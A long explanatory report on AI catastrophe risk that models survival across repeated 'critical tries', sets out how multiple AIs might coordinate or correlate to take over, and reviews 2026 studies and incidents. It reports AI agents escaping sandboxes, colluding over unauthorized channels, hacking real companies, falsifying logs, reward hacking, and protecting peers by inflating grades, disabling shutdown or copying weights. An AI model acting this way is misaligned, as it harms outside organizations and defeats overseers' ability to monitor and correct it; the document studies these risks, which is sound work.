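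The low ratings seem about right. None of the four had denied that some failures would be final, and their defenders said several times that the real disagreement was about how much people can learn in advance. Yudkowsky thinks they can learn too little, because experimenters can only use AIs that are too weak to kill them, and such an AI will know it is too weak. Lending somebody ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, since they can work out which sum is worth stealing. Byrnes similarly argues that if a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing one with a tenth of the yield, and then one with two tenths, doesn't make the full-sized bomb any safer. Marks wrote that the essay hadn't changed his mind about the value of work on weaker systems.

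In the survival model, this is a disagreement about *a* and *q*, the chances that the leader and the later developers, respectively, succeed. It matters more on the every-attempt reading, because the lessons of each attempt have to carry over to the next.

### The second try and the third

A later commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said the real trouble is having to keep succeeding, since a civilization that passes the first critical try will face a second, a third and a fourth. To survive indefinitely, the commenter thought, it could either learn so fast that the chance of failure on the *n*th attempt shrinks faster than 1/*n*, or stop after a limited number of attempts.

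This is nearly right, and it can be made exact. Number the attempts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let *pᵢ* be the chance that attempt *i* causes a catastrophe nobody can contain. If the attempts are independent, then

survival after *N* attempts = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*_N)

As *N* grows, the chance of surviving all *N* attempts levels off above zero if and only if the failure chances add up to a finite total and no single attempt is certain to fail. The chance of survival is at most e^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of the failure chances so far, so if *S* grows without limit, that chance falls to zero. If the total is finite, the failure chances after some point add up to less than one half. The chance of at least one failure among those later attempts is no more than that sum, so people have a better than even chance of surviving all of them.

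In each row below, the first attempt has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

| Failure chance of attempt *i* | Survival after 10 attempts | After 1,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 every time | 0.35 | near 0 | near 0 |
| 0.1/*i* | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 0.1/*i*² | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the middle row, the thousandth attempt has only one chance in 10,000 of killing everyone, but the chance of survival still falls slowly towards zero. The commenter's condition is slightly wrong, because the chances can shrink faster than 1/*i* and still have an infinite sum, as 0.1/(*i* log *i*) does. In practice, the number of attempts may matter more than the limit, since ten developers who each ran four critical systems a year would take 25 years to reach 1,000 attempts.

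The table also assumes that every developer learns from all the others. Suppose instead that ten developers make 100 attempts each and each learns only from its own, so that a developer's attempt number *j* has a failure chance of 0.1/*j*. The chance of surviving all 1,000 attempts is then about 0.5 percent, compared with 47 percent when the developers share their lessons.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, complained in the same thread that AI companies keep much of their safety evidence to themselves. He also expects several critical tries, because each generation of AIs will help build the next. If the only problems were one critical try and ordinary human overoptimism, he would put the chance of success at about two thirds. If two independent tries with those odds both had to succeed, the chance would fall to 44 percent. After adding secrecy, poor understanding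 of how AI works and, above all, the race between companies, he puts the chance of failure at around 80 or 90 percent if the companies go on as they plan to. His overall estimate of the chance of failure is lower, because governments might agree on good rules first.

Kokotajlo suggests two ways to remove a critical try from the series. Developers can make it less of a first try by testing the system in very realistic conditions, if they can keep it from noticing the test. They can also make it less critical with monitoring and layers of redundancy, so that failure isn't catastrophic. The first raises *q*, and the second raises *d*, the chance of containment. But he isn't confident that companies would take the time. In several war games run by his group, AIs warned their chief executives that they couldn't reliably align the next generation, and the people playing the executives told them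 to carry on.

One participant had high hopes for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, because it could catch an AI going wrong before the damage became permanent. Another replied that the company would then keep going, because otherwise OpenAI would catch up, and everyone would die later. He asked what interpretability changes in the long run "as opposed to that particular Tuesday". The mathematics supports the reply if the method catches the same fraction of failures every time. If it catches nine in ten, a risk of 0.1 each time becomes 0.01, and the chance of survival still falls toward zero, only more slowly. To prevent that, interpretability would have to keep improving or give people enough time to end the series.

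Yudkowsky thinks the series could end. When a commenter raised the problem of later generations, he replied that the prospect of other wars didn't make the Maginot Line any less of a single chance. This is true, but a country that survives one war still has to survive the next. Yudkowsky added that beyond some level of ability an ASI could easily align its successor. He thinks the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, might fall short of that level. It would still count as a victory if it could stabilize the world and was clever enough to notice when it couldn't align the next system. It would then stop, which was the commenter's other way out.

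### Why the title says "anyone"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title combines two claims. The first is that if any developer fails, everybody dies, wherever the failure happens and however careful the other developers were. The second is that anybody who builds a superintelligence will fail. The every-attempt reading depends only on the first claim, but if both are true, it hardly matters which reading is correct.

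If a leader and ten other developers, with no containment, each have a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of survival is 1 percent when the leader stops the others and practically zero when all eleven must succeed. Nobody should build the AI in either case, and a careful company gains almost nothing by building it first. If each has a 90 percent chance, the chance of survival is 90 percent when the leader stops the others and 31 percent when all must succeed, as before. The gap narrows again only when failure becomes very rare. At 99 percent each, the figures are 99 and 90 percent.

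Near the end of *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky explains why he expects nearly every attempt to fail. He imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use the methods behind successful space probes to make a contagious virus that stops people from ageing. The engineer would refuse, because those methods start with a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and nobody has such a design for the virus. He thinks people understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside a language model. His conclusion applies to superintelligence built "with anything remotely like modern methods", so "anyone" covers every builder who uses such methods, but not necessarily every future builder.

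The book also implies that containment is unlikely to succeed. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* summarizes its argument as saying that nobody can tell when they are about to build a dangerous AI, and that by the time a system's danger is clear, fighting back will be hopeless. In the model this puts *d* close to zero. The book therefore argues for a ban on all such projects, which the section "Proposals to limit how many projects make the attempt" discusses.

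A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first is about *a* and *q*, the second is about *d*, and the third is about how much people can improve *a*, *q* and *d* in time. The difference between the two readings matters unless the reader gives the pessimistic answer to all three questions.

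## Four ways a world with many powerful AIs could be lost

Whether one misaligned AI could overthrow humanity depends partly on which other AIs exist when it tries. In 2024, Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treated the first critical try as the first time AIs have a decisive strategic advantage. He distinguished four kinds of advantage, which differ in how many AI systems have to go wrong.

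### One agent, or many

An AI has a **unilateral** advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI, so only one AI has to go wrong. Most of Yudkowsky's examples are of this kind.

A set of AIs has a **coordination** advantage if its members can work together and would succeed if they did. All of them have to join in, so they need a way to agree on a plan.

AIs can also defeat people without a shared plan. Suppose one AI escapes from a laboratory and spreads across servers in one country, and a few days later another does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If enough AIs do this, people could lose control even if the AIs are fighting each other. Carlsmith calls this a **short-term correlation** advantage when the AIs would have to seek power within a relatively short period, and a **long-term correlation** advantage when they could do it over a relatively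 long one. He doesn't give a cutoff between the two. He also admits that "strategic advantage" is a stretch for AIs with no common strategy.

Counting agents is harder than counting developers, because a company running a million copies of a model could have one agent or a million. Carlsmith treats copies as one agent if they share a history and work for the same outcome in the world. He also includes successors that the model trains to have its goals. Copies that each pursue only their own interests are separate agents, and so are systems from two companies that happen to have similar goals.

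The last column of this table applies the report's two readings, which Carlsmith doesn't use.

| Kind of advantage | What must go wrong | Must the AIs communicate? | How people might prevent it | Which reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent | No | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent | Every-attempt, or one-attempt if the first such system stops all later ones |
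| Coordination | Every agent in a sufficiently powerful set | Yes, or find another way to agree | Rely less on AIs to restrain AIs, and keep them from coordinating | Neither, since one failure isn't enough |
| Short-term correlation | Every agent in such a set, at about the same time | No | Very hard, since blocking communication isn't enough | Neither, but a shared fault could sink everyone |
| Long-term correlation | Every agent in such a set, over a longer period | No | Notice and correct each failure before the next | Neither, though uncorrected failures add up |

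A long-term correlation advantage is easier to prevent than a short-term one, because if two escapes come six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins. But a long-term advantage is more dangerous if AIs do have it, because even loosely connected failures would be enough for the world to be lost.

### Using AIs to restrain AIs

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever has a unilateral advantage. He thinks this is possible if power stays spread out and defences keep improving, but much harder if one AI starts well ahead or can copy and improve itself very quickly. The trouble is that the obvious way to do it may create a coordination advantage instead. His argument goes like this:

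1. At some point, somebody builds an agent so powerful that only other powerful AI agents can keep it from having a unilateral advantage.
2. To stay safe, people rely on those other agents to restrain it.
3. All these agents together could then take over if they coordinated.

For example, it might take a superintelligent security system to stop a superintelligent hacker. People who can't follow what an AI assistant is doing might need a second AI to supervise it, and a country facing an AI-run army might want one of its own. Each of these precautions gives more power to AIs.

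Carlsmith considers the first step likely but not certain. AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own could do some of the restraining, as could ordinary technology whose workings people can check. Humans could do some of it too, perhaps helped by enhanced humans such as emulated brains. Some kinds of attack may also be much easier to stop than to carry out (see "Using AI to contain AI that goes wrong").

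Even if the first step is true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. A coordination advantage requires that the AIs *can* coordinate, and agents can be strong enough to restrain another agent without having any private way to talk to it. Carlsmith therefore thinks that research on AI coordination is neglected, and that blocking it could be an important defence against AIs only somewhat smarter than people. He expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent ones, especially where people can't understand what the AIs are doing. (There is a second gap in the argument. An AI that can stop an intruder can't necessarily help conquer the world, since a security system may have no access to weapons, factories or money.)

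AIs that can't communicate can still rebel at the same time, because they can react to the same event. A war or natural disaster might tempt many of them at once by making a grab for power more likely to succeed. One AI's rebellion could have the same effect. Others might join without any earlier agreement because they fear that its capture would leave them worse off, or hope for a share if it wins. Christiano had described a similar process, in which a local shock causes a few automated systems to fail, their failures enlarge the shock, and more systems fail as conditions move further from the ones they trained in.

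None of this shows that AIs will want to take over. Carlsmith points out that no person today could take over the world alone, but some groups may already have something like a coordination or correlation advantage, even if only over a single country. He asks how much of our calm about these groups comes from their good motives and how much from other obstacles to a takeover, and whether those obstacles would also hold back AIs.

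One commenter objected that the four types leave out an important route to disaster. People might gradually lose meaningful control because greater AI capability favours arrangements without human control, and AIs might gain a decisive advantage only afterwards. The commenter would also include processes that people could stop but won't. If this is right, there may be no moment when any particular developer fails, and neither reading describes the danger very well.

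### Eleven developers who fail together

In a multipolar world, where several actors hold AI systems of comparable power, a single AI may be unable to win alone. One developer's failure then need not be fatal, because other developers' systems can help stop the misaligned one. So the claim that every developer must succeed on the first try is too strong for such a world. But people would still be relying on most of the other systems being sound, so the main danger is that many of them fail together.

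In the earlier example, the leader and ten other developers each had a 90 percent chance of success, with no containment. The chance that all eleven would succeed was 0.31, assuming their chances were independent. If their chances are perfectly correlated, perhaps because everyone uses one alignment method that works for all of them or none, that figure rises to 0.90, which looks like a great improvement.

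But correlation also changes how many developers fail at once. With independent chances, at least one developer fails 69 percent of the time, but in more than half of those cases exactly one does, leaving ten sound systems that might stop the failed one. With perfect correlation, all eleven fail together, leaving no sound system to contain them. Containment could therefore raise the chance of avoiding disaster well above 0.31 when failures are independent, but if it depends on other AIs, it can't raise the chance much above 0.90 when they are perfectly correlated.

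In the next table, a catastrophe happens only if some minimum number of developers fail. Each developer has the same 90 percent chance of success in every column. In the middle column, all eleven developers share one outcome a fifth of the time, and their outcomes are independent the rest of the time.

| Failures needed for catastrophe | Survival if independent | If they share one outcome a fifth of the time | If perfectly correlated |
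|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.9997 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Correlation between developers' failures lowers the risk if one failure is fatal, but raises it greatly if six are needed. In the six-failure case, even the modest correlation in the middle column raises the risk from about 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 100, nearly seventy times as much. So a multipolar world is far safer than the every-attempt reading suggests if its developers fail for different reasons, but most of that safety depends on their failures being independent.

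The table treats developers as equally powerful, which they won't be. If one company's AIs run most of the world's computers, that company's failure and one other might be enough. To have a coordination advantage, the misaligned systems would also have to agree to act, so the table overstates that danger.

### Evidence that different models make the same mistakes

Today's models can't take over the world, but people can test whether their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Looking only at errors avoids counting two good models as alike just because both know the right answer.

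On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

Using different companies' models helped only a little. On Helm, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. If that pattern continues, models will make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate.

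The random baseline probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more likely to be chosen than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make good models appear to make the same error. Errors on exam questions are also weak evidence about whether models share hidden aims. They are more relevant to containment, since a monitoring AI has to detect the other system's mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same answers. It especially overrated models from its own developer.

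The same researchers also simulated hiring. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, about 0.3 percent, would get no interviews. When each firm instead chose a model at random from a pool of 20 made by five developers, around 20 percent got none. Some of them were presumably poor candidates who deserved to be rejected. Still, multiplying the chances as if the firms' decisions were independent would have given a figure that was far too low, and it is easy to make the same mistake when counting how many AIs might catch a dangerous one.

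*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts instead of exam answers. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training raised the average to 0.78. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

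If the models' errors are equally large, averaging *n* forecasts with correlation *r* reduces the random error as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* at 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a hundred models to only 1.3. Three humans with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1. This comparison is rough, because the human range comes from other research on other questions, and an event that surprises everybody pushes all forecasts wrong in the same direction. But the models' correlations are too high to treat them as separate opinions when using them as checks.

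### Evidence on collusion

Shared mistakes could produce one of Carlsmith's correlation advantages, but a coordination advantage requires AIs to cooperate against the people using them. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in teams that had to work together on jobs such as transferring hospital patients and assigning software tasks. They gave two agents in each team a private channel, without telling them to use it for anything improper, and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel.

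In 11 of the 19 models, the pair gained some advantage over the rest of the team, but even a tiny increase counted. If private channels made no difference, about half the models would still show an increase by chance, and 11 or more would do so about one time in three. When another model graded the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, only 2 of the 19 models scored at least one point higher. When the researchers told the pair to maximize its own joint reward, 15 of the 19 gained an advantage and 15 had clearly more collusive messages. The models could therefore collude when asked, but the headline count is weak evidence that they do so unasked.

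Most of the teams also used copies of one model, so the experiment provides little evidence about cooperation between different developers' AIs. A private channel gives two agents both secrecy and more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of the two.

Their hospital experiments do show that it matters which agents collude, not just how many. Pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than pairs of department agents, who had fewer ways to affect anyone else. Auditing the private messages and checking agents' claims against shared records each significantly reduced collusion. Both remedies suit AIs that people can still understand and monitor.

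Other experiments test whether an AI will protect another AI from the people overseeing it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models jobs at a fictional company. The tasks included grading another agent that would be shut down for poor results, and clearing a server that held the other agent's weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. All eight models sometimes protected the other agent, at rates as high as 99 percent, by inflating its grades, disabling the shutdown setting, behaving well only under observation, or copying the weights elsewhere.

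Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting a peer. But the models found records of their past dealings with the other agent, including a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 in the friendliest version, which is quite a strong hint that this relationship matters. In an example from the follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the company told Gemini 3.1 Pro to move only files from 2025 or later. Gemini changed the date on the other agent's weights so that they qualified, copied them, and cited the high trust score in its report.

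The two agents in these scenarios came from the same model family by default, so the 99 percent figure can't show that one company's AI would protect another company's. It may not show loyalty to AIs at all. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* replicated the study with five of the models and found that they still favoured agents with a better record of cooperation, although Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers then tested four models in a version where a low grade would get a human employee fired, and the models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

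This makes an AI conspiracy less likely, but it is only partly reassuring about containment, because a monitor that is lenient toward everyone will also be lenient toward a misaligned AI.

*PROVE* (2026) describes another way for checks to fail without a conspiracy. Two agents do tasks and check each other's work over ten episodes. Each must reject the other's work unless it has read the complete log, but the logs run to thousands of characters and the agents may exchange only a thousand. An agent that follows the rule therefore rejects correct work and is told each time that its verdict was wrong, so the feedback rewards approving unchecked work. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages through a package repository in July 2026 and together broke into another company's systems (see "Unauthorized actions by AI agents at four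 developers in 2026").

### Cooperating without a channel

That incident suggests it is hard to keep AIs from communicating. Even if people manage it, similar AIs may not need to communicate. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* using the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this two-player game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

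The researchers told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and collected ten decisions at each score. Eight of the nine models almost always defected when nobody mentioned similarity. As the score rose, six switched from always defecting to always cooperating somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but never at 100 percent. The older GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

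A selfish player might cooperate if it expects the other player to reason the same way. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If both are going to defect, each expects 1. Now suppose one considers cooperating instead, and believes there is a chance *b* that the other, reasoning in the same way, will too. It then expects 2*b* from cooperating, which is more than 1 if *b* is above one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. But many of the models used something like it, and in their written reasoning they appealed mostly to their own benefit and hardly ever to the good of both.

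If several misaligned AIs each concluded that the others would rebel under the same conditions, they could act together without exchanging a message, which blurs Carlsmith's line between coordination and correlation. Yudkowsky's footnote about bargaining superintelligences assumes they can negotiate, which would make cooperation even easier. Models from different companies might well think themselves similar enough to expect this of each other. Kundu and colleagues compared five models' answers to tests of moral judgement, personality and decision-making, and found similarity scores from 62 to 99 percent. The scores were much lower on a very hard knowledge exam.

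The models were also bad at judging what a score meant. Only two of the five recognized that a score based on coin tosses or die rolls was useless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. An AI might therefore join others on weak evidence, but someone could also mislead it with a false score.

Cooperation became much harder with more than two players. One reason could be that an AI has more players to worry about. If it thinks each of ten others has an independent 90 percent chance of following its lead, it should expect only a 35 percent chance that all ten will.

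## Unauthorized actions by AI agents at four developers in 2026

Experiments on collusion put AI agents in invented companies, so the results can't show how often real developers lose control of their systems. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all acknowledged that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers without permission. The break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers ask a model to attack a practice target to find out how much damage the model could do. Testers usually turn off some safeguards to measure the model's full capabilities.

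None of these agents could have disempowered humanity, so none of the incidents was a critical try. The incidents are evidence about how often developers make mistakes and how long the mistakes go unnoticed, but they provide very little evidence about whether anyone could stop a system that was able to take over.

### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software flaw. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI then invited outside investigators to study what went wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that nobody had authorized and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700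 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code, according to OpenAI. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

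OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack largely to tasks the agents couldn't do. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents wanted the solutions, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had the right answer but expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

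Some agents read the board, called the attack unethical in their written reasoning, and left. Another hesitated for the same reason, then continued after a fellow agent posted "GO". This was coordination between agents that people had meant to keep apart, though they all belonged to one developer.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. Staff traced a monitoring alert from 27 June to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. Staff found that somebody had taken control of the service. They repaired it and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The managers handling the outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

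Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, after a separate alert about agents breaking into its research systems, OpenAI discovered that the attackers were probably its own agents. It told the public on 21 July. By 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

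OpenAI says its software for monitoring a model's written reasoning would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach, but nobody had applied it to these tests. This is encouraging, although the claim is about the monitoring OpenAI had in late August, when its staff already knew what to look for.

The outside investigation was also limited. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover the earlier warning signs in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were small, but investigators rely on these records to find out what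 an AI did.

### One contractor and several developers

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Within a day the company found three incidents, the earliest from April. All three involved test environments run by Irregular, an Israeli company that evaluates AI systems for several developers. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

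In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and continued after recognizing that the company was real. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers, including one that belonged to a security firm. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed anything.

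In August, while gathering transcripts for a METR investigation of the company's incidents, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the company's disclosure of the break-in on 10 September. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

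Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during tests by Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google at the end of July, and that Google made sure the three companies knew. The public learned of the break-ins in September from the Wall Street Journal. Google said it hadn't needed to announce them because Gemini did no damage and stopped in all three cases.

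Meta disclosed a break-in at one company, which also happened during a test by Irregular. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Meta said that its model had not escaped from a secure test environment or carried out an advanced attack. Irregular told every affected developer about the problem in late July and later said it had fixed all the faults it knew of.

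| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| Anthropic, three organizations | April at the earliest | 24 July | Anthropic, searching old transcripts after OpenAI's announcement |
| Anthropic, the fourth incident | January | August | Anthropic, gathering transcripts for METR |
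| Google, three companies | May | End of July | Irregular |

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. In that time, Anthropic tested at least three more models in environments with the same fault, and each broke into somebody's systems. In the survival model, developers can improve from one attempt to the next only if they find out what went wrong before they try again.

Any single run was also unlikely to fail. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that made 100,000 similar runs should expect about four failures, though this estimate is rough because four of the six runs were of the same test against the same company. On the every-attempt reading, one model can therefore make a great many attempts before its developer builds the next one.

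### Four failures, or two

At first sight, these incidents fit the every-attempt reading well, because four of the leading developers made these mistakes within seven months. If companies with this much money and expertise make such mistakes, the chance *q* that a later developer succeeds may be uncomfortably low for everyone.

However, the four developers didn't fail independently. There were roughly two failures, one at OpenAI and one at Irregular, a contractor that served all four companies. The Irish Times connected Irregular with the Hugging Face breach too, but OpenAI's technical report places that breach in OpenAI's own test environment. OpenAI also had an incident involving Irregular, which OpenAI described as separate, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

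This is a small example of correlated failure. Counting four independent failures would make each developer seem more accident-prone than the evidence shows, and would underestimate how likely the developers are to fail together.

One advantage of the shared fault was that its discovery helped several companies at once. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and within days Irregular was warning its other clients. Before that, the fault had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

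Once online, the models behaved differently, which suggests that their failures were partly independent. Anthropic's research model stopped and, according to Google, so did Gemini, while Opus 4.7 kept going. But when Anthropic restarted its research model from various points in the incident, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Google's three cases would be more reassuring if Gemini also stopped in repeated replays.

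A fault in a contractor's network settings is easy to fix, but the models' willingness to attack is harder and may also have a shared cause. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it withdrew that assessment, saying it had relied too much on what Claude claimed to believe. It now finds that its models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and pursued their task recklessly. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI also concluded its breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

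Both companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for completing them. If a task is faulty, cheating may be the easiest or only way to get the reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and that the training then reinforced them.

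This makes a common cause plausible but doesn't prove it. Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's reasoning and couldn't find a single one. But if reinforcement learning on faulty tasks is the cause, developers may keep failing for the same reason even after they stop sharing contractors.

### What paused and what restarted

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, for two weeks according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, while other research was slowly resuming under new controls. The company restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

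Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. It restarted the internal ones fairly soon, but kept outside testers from running theirs on unreleased models for several weeks. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, Anthropic had restarted both kinds of evaluation and most of the training, although some high-risk tasks still needed manual review or better monitoring software.

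Neither company's pause bound any other developer. Google had known about its own incidents since the end of July, but the public hadn't, so few people knew enough to ask whether Google should pause too. Anthropic distinguished between one company slowing down and the whole field slowing down, which it said would take coordination between governments and industry (see "Proposals to limit how many projects make the attempt").

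In the survival model, one careful developer can achieve little alone. In the example of eleven developers with no containment, a pause that raised one developer's chance of success from 90 to 99 percent would raise the chance of survival only from 31 to about 35 percent. On the one-attempt reading, the same improvement would matter far more, provided that developer still finished first.

On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run again got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI responded with a broader pause covering most other work in which its most capable models use tools.

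### Disclosures in October and November

More details of the September episode came out on 16 November, when California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI's systems detected the agent within minutes but the run continued for two more hours before a person intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Detection within minutes would be a great improvement on July. But OpenAI had said in August that for the most severe alerts it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this was such an alert, the alleged two-hour delay far exceeded that target.

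California also says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, although it had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested these allegations, and the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These totals differ so much that any estimate of how often developers fail depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

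Another incident began outside the large developers. On 20 October, about 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, looking for administrators' login details and the answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist. Trajectory Labs, a research company, was running the agents to study how they would handle an impossible task, and had repeatedly told them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's Russian account, *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, Epoch AI detected the agents and gave them a channel for contacting its staff. In three hours they sent 487 messages through it and more than 36,000 requests to a test page. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents returned to the real one.

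Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had explained that impossible tasks and extreme persistence helped cause the Hugging Face attack. Trajectory Labs was deliberately testing that combination but did not keep its agents away from a real website. The every-attempt reading covers deployers as well as developers because a customer can use a model carelessly even if its developer is careful.

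Agents also caused trouble in ordinary use. In late November the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reported that Meta's Muse had read an employee's private messages. It also reported that two agents from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on employees' accounts at a security firm. The xAI agents obtained no employee data, and Meta called its cases isolated.

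### Why surviving these failures proves little

Everyone survived these incidents and people learned from them, as the first-try argument predicts for systems too weak to take over, so this isn't much of an objection to the every-attempt reading. The incidents are better evidence about whether developers can learn enough from weaker systems to succeed with stronger ones.

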